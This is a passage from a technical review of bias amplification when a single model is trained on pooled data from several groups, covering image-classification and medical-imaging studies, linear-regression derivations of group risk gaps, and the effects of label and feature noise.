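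The amount of data should also matter. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a network adopts a complex feature only when there are enough examples for the feature to save more bits in encoding the data than it takes to describe. Their semi-synthetic experiments followed this pattern. If the same trade-off applies to groups, amplification should change as the number of images per class grows, and CIFAR-100 is large enough to test this.

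### Faces and household objects

Bell and Sagun tested whether the effect occurs with real groups using FairFace, a collection of 97,698 photographs of faces. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to sort the faces into nine age ranges and treated each of the seven race annotations as a group. The groups were the same size and had the same mix of ages.

The pooled network was least accurate on black-annotated faces. For all but one of the other groups, the accuracy gap with black-annotated faces was wider in the pooled network than with separate models. When Bell and Sagun used white-annotated faces as the baseline instead, the gap was always narrower in the pooled network.

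Both comparisons include the pair of black- and white-annotated faces, and the gap between them can't both grow and shrink. If "lower" refers to the size of the gap, this pair must be the single exception in the first comparison. If it refers to the signed difference, pooling favoured white-annotated faces over every other group, including black-annotated ones. The second reading would be more troubling, and a table of accuracies for each group would show which is right.

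The annotations are a weak point. Three crowd workers chose one race label for each photograph by majority vote, so the groups reflect how strangers see a face. This is why Bell and Sagun write "black-annotated" and "white-annotated". The age labels are also guesses. If the workers judged age less reliably for some groups, the noisier labels would explain part of those groups' lower accuracy.

With seven groups, the pooled network also trained on seven times as many faces as each separate network. The extra faces all belonged to other groups, but the network presumably still learned a good deal from them about ageing in general. The ratio therefore depends on how much each group gained from the other groups' data, which may have nothing to do with competition between them.

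The other real dataset was Dollar Street, which contains 23,724 photographs of people and everyday objects from homes around the world, sorted into 138 classes. Bell and Sagun divided it into quarters by household income. They trained a one-layer classifier on features from a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The ResNet had 18 layers according to the paper's main text, but 50 according to its appendix.

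The gap between the poorest quarter of households and each of the others was wider under the pooled model, while the gap between the richest quarter and the two middle ones narrowed slightly. The gap between richest and poorest grew whichever group served as the baseline. Pooling thus seems to have disadvantaged the poorest households in particular.

The groups were equal in size but did not have the same mix of objects, because some objects had too few pictures from some income levels. This weakens the result considerably. If an object appears mostly in photographs from rich homes, a pooled model can use signs of wealth to identify it and will then tend to miss it in poor homes. A separate model trained only on poor homes can rely on such signs much less. The wider gap could therefore come from the familiar problem of spurious correlation.

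The pretrained features are another possible source of bias, since ImageNet has too few pictures from many parts of the world. Bell and Sagun accept that this could make poorer homes harder to classify, but say it can't explain amplification because the pooled and separate models use the same features. That conclusion seems too strong. If the features describe poor homes badly, a classifier fitted to all four quarters may learn rules that suit the other three, while a separate classifier can make better use of the limited information the features contain about poor homes. The pretraining would then affect the pooled gap more than the separate one.

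The data were also sparse, with an average of about 43 pictures per object in each income quarter before any of the 23,724 were discarded. The FairFace experiment is the better controlled of the two, because ages were matched and the network was trained from scratch.

### Later measurements

Large accuracy gaps between classes are fairly common even with balanced data. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports severe differences in accuracy between ImageNet classes with equal numbers of training images, and finds that a network's internal features are more widely spread for the harder classes. But differences between classes in one model can't show amplification, because measuring it requires a comparison with separate models.

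Nobody seems to have repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with the same design. The closest studies come from medicine. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs of light, medium and dark skin. Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, trained networks to outline the left caudate, a structure deep in the brain, in synthetic scans. They deformed it either strongly or weakly in the hard group.

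| Experiment | Measure | Separate gap | Pooled gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, skin lesions | AUC | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| Shah and colleagues, skin lesions | Balanced accuracy | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| Danaee and colleagues, strong deformation | Dice score | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Danaee and colleagues, weak deformation | Dice score | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

AUC is the chance that the network rates a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on malignant lesions and its accuracy on benign ones. The Dice score measures how well the network's outline overlaps the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. For the skin lesions, the gap is the difference between the best and worst of the three groups.

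The lesion result looks strong. Shah and colleagues balanced the diagnoses, ran the experiment 20 times and found a wider gap between groups with the pooled network than with separate ones, on both measures. The group that did worse with pooling was the one with the lightest skin, whose AUC fell from 0.87 with its own network to 0.83 with the pooled one. The darkest-skinned group scored 0.93 either way. The hard group therefore need not be the one that people expect to be disadvantaged.

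Every network in this experiment, however, trained on 165 images, so the pooled network saw only about 55 from each group. The light-skinned group may have done worse with the pooled network simply because that network had a third as many pictures of light skin as the one trained on light skin alone. Bell and Sagun's experiment doesn't have this problem because they kept the number per group fixed and let the total grow. The 20 runs also overlapped heavily, because the combined collections contained just 216 suitable images of the darkest skin and each run needed 165 for training and 50 for testing. The standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC between runs therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

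The brain scans provide weaker evidence. Under strong deformation, the gap grew only because the hard group's Dice score fell from 0.89 with its own network to 0.88 with the pooled one, and rounding could account for much of that difference. The total training size was again fixed, at 126 scans, so the pooled network had half as many deformed scans to learn from as the hard group's own network. Danaee and colleagues suggest that the pooled network fits the easy scans first and underfits the deformed ones, much as Bell and Sagun would predict, but a shortage of deformed scans would have the same effect.

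The comparisons using networks trained on only one group are more informative. A network trained only on strongly deformed scans scored 0.88 on the ordinary ones, while a network trained only on ordinary scans scored 0.75 on the deformed ones. Training on the hard group prepared the network fairly well for the easy group, but training worked much less well in the other direction. The CIFAR-100 task has no equivalent comparison because its two groups share no classes.

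Balanced data don't always produce amplification. In *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*, the prostate outlines were best for both Black and White patients when the training data contained equal numbers of each, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The test used only 32 matched pairs of patients, so a small gap could have gone undetected. Subramonian and colleagues found a clearer exception with a convolutional network trained on coloured handwritten digits. The colours were balanced, but one had many more wrong labels in the training data. The gap between the colours was much smaller when one model was trained on both than when a separate model was trained on each.

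## Why shared weights fit one group better

It is hard to tell which property of the data widened a gap between groups in an image network, because the network's behaviour depends on many things at once. Linear regression is simple enough to analyse by hand, and one feature is enough to show the effect.

Suppose each example has a single feature $x$ with mean zero. Group 1 supplies a share $p_1$ of the data and group 2 the remaining $p_2$. The feature has variance $a_1$ in group 1 and $a_2$ in group 2. The label is $w_1 x$ plus noise in group 1 and $w_2 x$ plus noise in group 2, and the true weights differ by $\delta = w_2 - w_1$.

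Lending is a plausible real-world example. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) point out that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups, so the same score may call for different predictions for different groups. They add that American law is commonly read as forbidding lenders to use a different model for each group, so lenders would have to use the same weights for everyone.

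### The shared weight is a compromise

With ample data, the average squared error of a pooled model with weight $w$ is

$$p_1 a_1 (w - w_1)^2 + p_2 a_2 (w - w_2)^2 + \text{noise}$$

The noise term doesn't depend on $w$. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives

$$\bar w = \frac{p_1 a_1 w_1 + p_2 a_2 w_2}{p_1 a_1 + p_2 a_2}$$

The pooled weight is an average of the two groups' true weights, with each group counting in proportion to its share of the data times its feature variance. Variance matters because a wrong weight produces larger errors where the feature takes larger values, so least squares gives a weight closer to the true weight of the group whose feature varies more.

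Each group's test risk is its feature variance times the squared distance between $\bar w$ and its own true weight:

$$R_1 = \frac{a_1 (p_2 a_2)^2 \delta^2}{(p_1 a_1 + p_2 a_2)^2}, \qquad R_2 = \frac{a_2 (p_1 a_1)^2 \delta^2}{(p_1 a_1 + p_2 a_2)^2}$$

and the ratio between them is

$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} = \frac{p_1^2\, a_1}{p_2^2\, a_2}$$

The ratio of the groups' prediction errors depends on the square of group size but only on the first power of feature variance, because variance has two opposing effects. Higher variance in a group moves the shared weight closer to the value that fits that group best, which contributes a squared factor to the ratio. But it also increases the prediction error that any remaining error in the weight causes for that group, which cancels one of the two factors.

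The table shows three cases with $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, so $\delta = 1$.

| Shares | Feature variances | Shared weight | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

In the first case, the groups' rules differ, but the shared weight is wrong by the same amount for both, so pooling hurts them equally. In the second, the groups are the same size, but the difference in spread alone produces a gap between them. In the third, a fourfold difference in group size produces a sixteenfold difference in risk.

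Given enough data, separate models would learn $w_1$ and $w_2$ exactly in all three cases. The separate gap is then zero, so the whole pooled gap comes from sharing the weight.

The smaller group can have the lower risk. The two risks are equal when $p_1/p_2 = \sqrt{a_2/a_1}$. If the variances are $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$, this happens when group 1 makes up about 41 per cent of the data, so at 45 per cent group 1 would be a minority and still have the lower risk.

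### More groups and more features

The square on group size also turns up in a quite different literature. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, studied organisations, such as hospitals, that decide whether to build a model together. In their basic problem, each participant wants to estimate its own true average, and the shared estimate is the average of all the samples. If the true averages vary between participants with variance $\tau^2$, the expected squared error of participant $j$ is

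$$\frac{\text{average noise variance}}{\text{total samples}} + \tau^2 \Big[ \sum_{i \neq j} p_i^2 + \Big(\sum_{i \neq j} p_i\Big)^2 \Big]$$

With two participants, the bracketed term is twice the square of the other participant's share. The expected squared difference between two true averages is $2\tau^2$, so the formula agrees with the one-feature result for equal variances. Donahue and Kleinberg show that the same formula holds for linear regression when samples far outnumber features.

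The formula also applies to more than two groups. If a group with 20 per cent of the data is pooled with a single group that has the other 80, its error from the mismatch is $1.28\tau^2$. If the other 80 per cent comes from eight groups with 10 per cent each, its error falls to $0.72\tau^2$, because their differences partly average out. Each of the eight has an error of $0.92\tau^2$, so the group with 20 per cent now has the smallest error. These figures assume that the groups' true averages are unrelated to one another. Eight groups with nearly the same rule would act much like one large group.

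With many features, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_s$ takes the place of the variance $a_s$. It records how widely group $s$ is spread in every direction, and the shared weights become

$$\bar w = (p_1\Sigma_1 + p_2\Sigma_2)^{-1}(p_1\Sigma_1 w_1 + p_2\Sigma_2 w_2)$$

Fallah and colleagues derive a slightly more general form of this result, which replaces each group's share of the data with a chosen importance. They conclude that giving two groups equal importance does not mean giving their two rules equal weight. Economists had already found something similar in regressions on mixed populations, where a group's influence on the estimate depends on its size and on how much the explanatory variables vary within it.

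The gap depends on each group's spread in the directions where the rules differ, so a group's overall spread is not enough to predict it. Take two equal groups and two uncorrelated features. The first feature has variance 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, and the second has variance 1 in group 1 and 2 in group 2. If the rules differ by 1 on the first feature only, the risk is 0.22 for group 1 and 0.44 for group 2. If they differ by 1 on the second feature only, the two risks swap. If they differ by 1 on both, each group has a risk of 0.67 and the gap disappears, although both groups have a higher risk than in either of the other cases.

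### With a limited amount of data

Real separate models don't find the true weights exactly, so they have a gap of their own. For ordinary least squares with $n_s$ examples and $d$ features, the error in the weights comes entirely from label noise. If the features are Gaussian, its average covariance is $\sigma^2\Sigma_s^{-1}/(n_s - d - 1)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. To turn this into test risk, one multiplies by $\Sigma_s$ and adds up over the features, and the spread cancels:

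$$R_s = \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n_s - d - 1} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 \varphi_s}{1 - \varphi_s}, \qquad \varphi_s = \frac{d}{n_s} < 1$$

Here $\varphi_s$ is the features-to-samples ratio within the group.

Suppose 1,000 examples with 50 features are split 80 to 20 between two groups with the same feature covariance and a noise variance of 1. The large group has $\varphi_1 = 50/800$ and a risk of about 0.07. The small group has $\varphi_2 = 50/200$ and a risk of about 0.33. The separate gap is about 0.27, and it comes only from the difference in sample size.

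For the pooled model, let $D^2$ be the mean squared rule difference, which is the average squared difference between the two rules' noiseless answers on a new example. To leading order, meaning that random error in the shared weights is ignored, the risks are $p_2^2D^2$ and $p_1^2D^2$, so the gap is

$$(p_1^2 - p_2^2)\,D^2 = 0.60\,D^2$$

The gap is zero if the rules agree and 0.60 if $D^2 = 1$.

This approximation turns out to be better than it looks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, found the limiting risk of a pooled linear model when the numbers of features and examples grow together. For Gaussian features with equal covariances, their formula for group 2 can be rearranged as

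$$R_2 = \frac{\sigma^2\varphi}{1-\varphi} + D^2\Big[p_1^2 + p_1p_2\,\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\Big]$$

where $\varphi = d/n$ for the whole dataset. Group 1 has $p_2^2$ in place of $p_1^2$, and everything else is the same. The first term is the effect of label noise. The last arises because the spread of each group in a finite sample differs a little from its true spread, so the compromise lands in slightly the wrong place. Both corrections raise the two risks equally and drop out of the gap, which stays at $0.60D^2$.

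| Model | Risk, large group | Risk, small group | Gap | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | |
| Pooled, $D^2 = 0$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled, $D^2 = 0.44$ | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Pooled, $D^2 = 1$ | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2.25 |

The break-even point is $D^2 \approx 0.27/0.60 \approx 0.44$. Below it, pooling narrows the gap, mainly because the small group gains from the extra data. Above it, the shared weights fit the small group so badly that the gap is wider than with separate models. The general expression, still for equal noise and equal covariances, is

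$$D^2_{\text{break-even}} = \frac{\sigma^2\varphi}{(p_1-\varphi)(p_2-\varphi)}$$

The amplification ratio is $D^2$ divided by this quantity, as long as the groups differ in size and each has more examples than features.

Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, with the group proportions and everything else unchanged, lowers the break-even point to about 0.03. At $D^2 = 1$, the amplification ratio rises from 2.25 to 31 while the pooled gap stays at 0.60. The ratio rises because the separate models become accurate enough that hardly any gap remains between them.

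These are averages over many training sets, and the result from a single set can be quite different. This is because, as Fallah and colleagues show, a small error in the shared weights near the best compromise barely changes the overall loss but can help one group and hurt the other by a much larger amount. In the first one-feature case, with two equal groups, suppose sampling error moves the weight from 0.50 to 0.55. The average risk rises by only 1 per cent, from 0.25 to 0.2525, but the groups' risks become 0.30 and 0.20, a gap of 0.10 where the theory predicts none. Fallah and colleagues also prove, for a closely related estimator and groups with evenly spread features and different rules, that with enough data a given group has roughly an even chance of doing better than it would under the ideal compromise. When the expected gap is small, one training run is therefore poor evidence about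 which group pooling favours.

### When the separate gap vanishes

When $\varphi_s < 1$, the expected risk of a separate least-squares model is $\sigma^2\varphi_s/(1-\varphi_s)$, which does not depend on the group's feature spread or true weights. Separate models for two groups with the same size and label noise therefore have the same expected risk. Unequal label noise would create a gap between their risks.

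Subramonian and colleagues analysed plain ridge regression alongside their theory of model size. In one setting, the two groups have equal sizes and equal noise but different rules, and the features have variance 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. The ridge penalty is $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, small enough to approximate least squares. They report amplification in this setting at every features-to-samples ratio $\varphi$ they plotted, and they describe it as largest when $\varphi$ is close to 1 or far below 1.

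Their formula for separate models covers ridge regression with any penalty. It replaces $\lambda$ with an effective penalty $\kappa_s$, which solves

$$\kappa_s = \lambda + \kappa_s\,\varphi_s\,\Big\langle \frac{a}{a+\kappa_s}\Big\rangle$$

where $a$ runs over the group's feature variances in its principal directions and the angle brackets mean an average over them. With $q_s = \langle a^2/(a+\kappa_s)^2\rangle$, the risk is

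$$R_s = \frac{\sigma_s^2\varphi_s q_s + \kappa_s^2\,\langle \theta_s a/(a+\kappa_s)^2\rangle}{1 - \varphi_s q_s}$$

where $\theta_s$ measures the typical squared size of the true weights. The first term in the numerator is the effect of noise, and the second is the error from shrinking the weights. When $\varphi_s < 1$ and $\lambda$ goes to zero, $\kappa_s$ goes to zero and $q_s$ goes to 1. The shrinkage error disappears and the least-squares formula returns.

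The pooled formula is longer, but part of it becomes simple when all the features in a group have the same variance, the noise is equal, $\varphi$ is below 1 and the penalty vanishes. Label noise then adds $\sigma^2\varphi\,a_s/k$ to the risk of group $s$, where $k$ is the positive solution of

$$\frac{p_1a_1}{k+\varphi a_1} + \frac{p_2a_2}{k+\varphi a_2} = 1$$

Both groups share the same random error in the weights, and it costs each of them in proportion to its feature variance. The rest of the risk is the cost of the compromise, with corrections for limited data like those in the equal-covariance case. Solving the full equations for the setting of Subramonian and colleagues gives these risks:

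| $\varphi$ | Separate, group 1 | Separate, group 2 | Pooled, group 1 | Pooled, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 6.30 | 3.24 |

Each group has half the data, so $\varphi_s$ is twice $\varphi$, and the separate gap in the first four rows is zero except for a small amount caused by the penalty. At $\varphi = 0.10$, that amount is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ and the pooled gap is about 0.08, so the amplification ratio is about 200,000. With a penalty ten times smaller, the ratio would be about 2 million, but no prediction would change noticeably. The size of the ratio in this range therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of $\lambda$, and no ordinary simulation could measure a separate gap this small.

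The claim that amplification occurs everywhere is thus nearly correct but much less informative than it sounds. At small $\varphi$, it means only that the pooled gap is not zero. The exception is near $\varphi = 0.15$, where the pooled gap passes through zero and the ratio falls below 1, though over a range far too narrow to show on a plot. Subramonian and colleagues describe a dip in the pooled gap at about 0.25, but by their equations it is nearer 0.15, and the gap is back to 0.19 by $\varphi = 0.25$.

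The favoured group changes at that crossing point. When data are plentiful, most of the error comes from the compromise between the two groups' rules, and group 2 does worse because the shared weights lie closer to group 1's rule. When data are scarcer, most of it comes from random error in the weights, and group 1 does worse because its wider features double the loss from the same weight error.

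The last row is more reliable evidence. At $\varphi = 0.75$, the groups differ even when their models are trained separately, because each model has fewer examples than features and its data can't determine all the weights. Pooling widens this real gap from 0.33 to about 3.1, roughly ninefold.

Even when groups share a rule, a pooled model can produce a gap between them if they differ in spread. With $\delta = 0$ and the other settings unchanged, the pooled risks at $\varphi = 0.05$ are 0.07 for group 1 and 0.035 for group 2, compared with 0.11 each for separate models. The ratio is infinite because the separate models have no gap, yet pooling lowers the risk for both groups. In *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026) give a related reason not to split such data. For groups that share a rule and differ only in their average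 features, they argue that a well-tuned pooled ridge model predicts better than a weighted average of well-tuned group models, provided the true weights have no preferred direction. However, they measured the error on one common test population, so their result doesn't cover the gap between groups.

The lack of a gap between separately trained models also limits the comparison with image experiments. Bell and Sagun started with a group that was harder to learn even when a network was trained on that group alone. In a linear model with equal group sizes, equal noise and more examples than features in each group, no group is harder to learn alone. A group with unusual weights or narrow features does worse only when one model is trained on all the groups.

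## What label noise does to the gap

Separate models for two equally large groups can perform equally well when the groups' labels are equally noisy, but real labels are often noisier for one group. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) give the example of a language model that extracts disease labels from radiology reports less reliably in some languages than in others. Wrong labels are also common, making up roughly 5 per cent of labels in real datasets according to an estimate cited in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026). Unequal noise creates a gap between the separate models, which pooling the data can narrow or widen.

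### Borrowing from the cleaner group

Take 1,000 examples with 50 features, divided equally between two groups with the same labelling rule and the same feature variance. The noise variance is 1 in group 1 and 2 in group 2. Separate least-squares models have risks of $50/449 \approx 0.11$ and $2 \times 50/449 \approx 0.22$. The pooled model has the same risk for both groups:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2}\cdot\frac{d}{n-d-1} = 1.5 \times \frac{50}{949} \approx 0.08$$

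Pooling removes the gap, so the amplification ratio is zero. Both groups follow the same rule, so group 1's cleaner labels help the model estimate the weights that group 2 needs. Group 2 gains more, but group 1 also gains, because doubling the number of examples more than makes up for group 2's noisier labels.

The cleaner group doesn't always gain from pooling. If group 2's noise variance is 5, the separate risks are 0.11 for group 1 and 0.56 for group 2, and the pooled risk is 0.16, so group 1 would be better off with its own model. In this example, pooling hurts group 1 once group 2's noise variance exceeds about 3.2, but the ratio is zero both above and below that value.

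### When one group's features are more widely spread

Suppose the groups still share a rule, but every feature has variance 2 in one group and 1 in the other. As before, error in the shared weights adds twice as much prediction error for the group with variance 2, whichever group's labels caused the error in the weights. The table starts from the earlier case of equal noise and then varies the noise, with equal group sizes and a features-to-samples ratio of $\varphi = 0.05$.

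| Noise variance, wide group | Noise variance, narrow group | Separate risk, wide | Separate risk, narrow | Pooled risk, wide | Pooled risk, narrow | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.071 | 0.035 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.058 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.4 |

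Doubling the wide group's noise raises the pooled gap from 0.035 to 0.058, but it raises the separate gap by more, so the ratio is below 1. In the last row, the narrow group has the noisier labels and does worse than the wide group with separate models, but the wide group does worse with the pooled model. Both groups do better with the pooled model than with separate models in every row, including the two that count as amplification.

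With plentiful data, the ratio is approximately

$$\frac{(r-1)(cr+1)}{(r+1)^2\,|c-1|}$$

where $r$ is the wide group's feature variance divided by the narrow group's, and $c$ is the same ratio for the noise variances. For $r = 2$ this exceeds 1 only when $c$ lies between about 0.73 and 1.43. Amplification from noise alone therefore requires fairly similar noise levels, unless the features are spread very differently.

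If the labelling rules differ as well, more noise can shrink the pooled gap. In the earlier case with different rules, the pooled risks at $\varphi = 0.05$ were 0.32 for the wide group and 0.48 for the narrow one. Doubling the noise in both groups raises them to 0.39 and 0.52. The gap falls from 0.16 to 0.12 because the risk rises more for the wide group, which started lower.

### Noise when features are nearly as many as examples

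In simulations by Subramonian and colleagues, a higher noise ratio raised the pooled gap of overparameterised models most when $\varphi$ was close to 1. The separate gap also tended to grow with the ratio.

The least-squares formulas suggest that this happens because, as $\varphi$ approaches 1 from below, the data barely determine some combinations of weights, so small errors in the labels produce large errors in those combinations. With the feature variances in the table, doubling the wide group's noise adds about 0.02 to the pooled gap at $\varphi = 0.05$ and about 2.4 at $\varphi = 0.9$. The noise ratio is a slightly misleading way to describe this effect, because raising one group's noise while the other's stays fixed also raises the total noise.

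Subramonian and colleagues also derive an approximation for power-law covariances, in which the feature variance in the $k$-th direction is $k^{-\beta_s}$. They take $\beta_1 > \beta_2$, so group 2's features are more widely spread in every direction after the first, and the ratio between the variances, $k^{\beta_1-\beta_2}$, keeps growing. The approximation treats this ratio as infinite. For equal groups it gives

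$$\text{separate gap} \to \frac{2\varphi}{1-2\varphi}\,|\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2|, \qquad \text{pooled gap} \to \frac{2\varphi}{1-2\varphi}\,\sigma_2^2$$

and therefore an amplification ratio of

$$\frac{c}{|c-1|}, \qquad c = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The simpler formula above gives the same answer when $r$ goes to infinity. The ratio is zero when group 2's labels are noiseless, reaches 1 at $c = 0.5$, is infinite at $c = 1$, and falls back towards 1 as $c$ increases further.

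With $\varphi = 0.2$ and noise variances of 1 and 2, separate models have risks of 0.67 for group 1 and 1.33 for group 2. The pooled model leaves group 2's risk at 1.33 and lowers group 1's to zero, so the gap doubles even though neither group does worse. Group 2's examples almost entirely determine the pooled weights, and an error in those weights that is noticeable for group 2's wide features is negligible for group 1's narrow ones.

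Subramonian and colleagues report that the approximation generally matched simulations at $\varphi = 0.2$, although the separate gap did not rise steeply as $c$ approached zero. Treating the variance ratio as infinite is a strong simplification. Their simulations used 400 examples, and therefore 80 features at this $\varphi$, so the ratio would run only from 1 to 80 even if the exponents differed by 1. The effect of differing rules also disappears in the limit, though they note that it can remain if the rules differ most where the features vary least.

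The approximation can't explain what happens near $\varphi = 1$, although the paper presents it as an explanation. It requires each group to have at least as many examples as features, so $\varphi$ can be at most 0.5 when the groups are the same size.

### Coloured digits

Subramonian and colleagues found that pooling narrowed the gap in an experiment on Colored MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits coloured red or green. In the usual version, colour is a false clue to the label. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that ordinary training on that version gives only 3.4 per cent accuracy on the combination of label and colour where the model does worst. Subramonian and colleagues removed the clue by choosing each digit's colour at random, and treated the two colours as groups.

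The researchers trained networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. In the training set, they flipped the labels of red digits with probability 0.05 and green digits with probability 0.25. They trained one small convolutional network on both colours together and a separate one on each colour, with 10 random seeds. The pooled gap stayed low throughout training while the separate gap became much larger, as their theory had predicted.

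The prediction follows from the case of equal feature variances. Red and green digits have the same shapes and the same correct answers, so a pooled model should do about equally well on both. A network trained on green digits alone has only the noisy labels to learn from.

This is the main test of the theory on realistic images. It confirms deamplification but gives no support to the prediction that pooling can amplify a gap on balanced data. Bell and Sagun's experiments with photographs do show amplification, but nobody measured the feature variances, noise levels and labelling rules that the theory would need to predict it.

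The experiment also matches the theory less closely than it appears to. Subramonian and colleagues treat the probability of a flip as a noise variance, but flipping labels also shrinks their average. If the two labels are coded as −1 and 1, flipping a share $p$ of them multiplies the average label by $1-2p$, which is 0.9 for red digits and 0.5 for green. A linear regression would therefore find smaller weights for green digits, as though the groups had different rules. A classifier is less affected because its prediction depends only on the sign of its output. The theory also describes training to convergence, whereas these networks trained for only 80 steps on batches of 250 images.

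One further set of runs fixed the label noise for red digits at 0.05 and varied it for green digits. More noise in the green labels generally widened the separate gap and left the pooled gap low. Another set kept the noise at 0.05 for both colours and widened the network's second-to-last layer. This seemed to reduce the pooled gap until it levelled off, as the theory predicts when $\varphi$ is below 1, but the separate gap did not shrink towards zero. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that the two colours' feature covariances may differ after all, though with 10 seeds, chance alone would keep an absolute difference above zero.

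The test labels had no added errors. If they had been as noisy as the training labels, even a perfect network would have scored 95 per cent on red digits and 75 per cent on green. That 20-point difference would have appeared in both gaps and pushed the ratio towards 1.

### Mistakes in one direction

Symmetric flips are a mild kind of noise. Suppose an image has a 60 per cent chance of being positive. If a quarter of all labels are flipped, the chance that its label is positive falls to 55 per cent, so "positive" is still the better prediction. If instead a quarter of the positives are mislabelled as negative and no negatives are changed, the chance falls to 45 per cent, and a model that fits the labels will predict "negative". In Massart noise, the flip rate varies between examples but stays below one half. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys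 this and other kinds of noise.

One-directional errors are common in medicine, where doctors may miss a disease more often in some patients than in others. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, argue that the effect on a pooled model depends on whether it can tell the groups apart. They write the model's target as

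$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\,p(a \mid x)$$

where $a$ is the group. If an image reveals the group, only one term remains, and the network learns that group's labels, mistakes included. If it doesn't, the network learns a mixture in which the other group's correct labels dilute the mistakes.

Researchers mislabelled 25 per cent of one group's positive cases in eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute. Accuracy didn't fall significantly where a classifier identified patients' group with an AUC below 0.9. Where the AUC was above 0.9, accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group but mostly not for the other group. But every combination above 0.9 used chest X-rays and every one below it used skin or retinal images, so the type of image could also explain the difference.

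Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this problem by using one collection of mammograms throughout. The task was to recognise dense breast tissue. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30 per cent of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense. When the group was a random third of the images, which a network can't tell apart from the rest, the share of its dense cases that the pooled network found fell only from 0.916 to 0.910. When the group was the 2.7 per cent of images from Fujifilm machines, which a network can tell apart perfectly, the share fell from 0.923 to 0.750, even though far fewer labels were wrong. The other manufacturers' results barely moved.

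Part of the Fujifilm loss comes from the decision threshold, since false positives in that group fell as well. The threshold matters even more when the validation labels used to set it contain the same mistakes. When the mislabelling was in the Hologic images, which make up 89 per cent of the collection, the network found 89.8 per cent of that group's dense cases with a threshold set on correct labels, but only 51.8 per cent with one set on biased labels.

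Neither team trained separate models, so amplification ratios can't be calculated from their results. The results do suggest a limit to the borrowing in the linear case, where the pooled model can't use a different rule for each group. The network trained on coloured digits received colour as input and still had a low pooled gap, probably because symmetric flips leave the better answer unchanged.

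That protection ends when more than half the labels are wrong. Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the minority groups of a collection of bird photographs and tested a method that corrects each label using similar images. As the share of flipped labels in those groups rose from 10 to 60 per cent, accuracy on the worst-off group fell from 88.1 to 7.5 per cent.

### Noise in the features

With unlimited data, random label noise averages out of a linear regression, but feature noise does not. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, showed that the same amount of feature noise in two groups can produce unequal losses, even when both groups have unlimited data and the same labelling rule.

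Suppose an exam score $x$ measures a student's knowledge $z$ with random error $u$, and the aim is to predict $y = z$. Least squares makes the slope too shallow:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

An unusually high score is partly luck, so the best prediction is closer to the average than the score itself. But when one line is fitted to two groups, predictions move toward the average of the whole population, which makes them worse for the group whose own average is farther from it.

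In Khani and Liang's example, knowledge has mean 1 and variance 0.5 in one group and mean 4 and variance 1 in the other, and the noise variance is 1 for everyone. The line fitted to the pooled data has slope 8/11. It overestimates the low-scoring group by 0.27 on average and underestimates the high-scoring group by 0.55. Khani and Liang describe the high-scoring group as twice as common, but their numbers are consistent only with the low-scoring group being twice as common.

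| Model | Squared error, low-scoring group | Squared error, high-scoring group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
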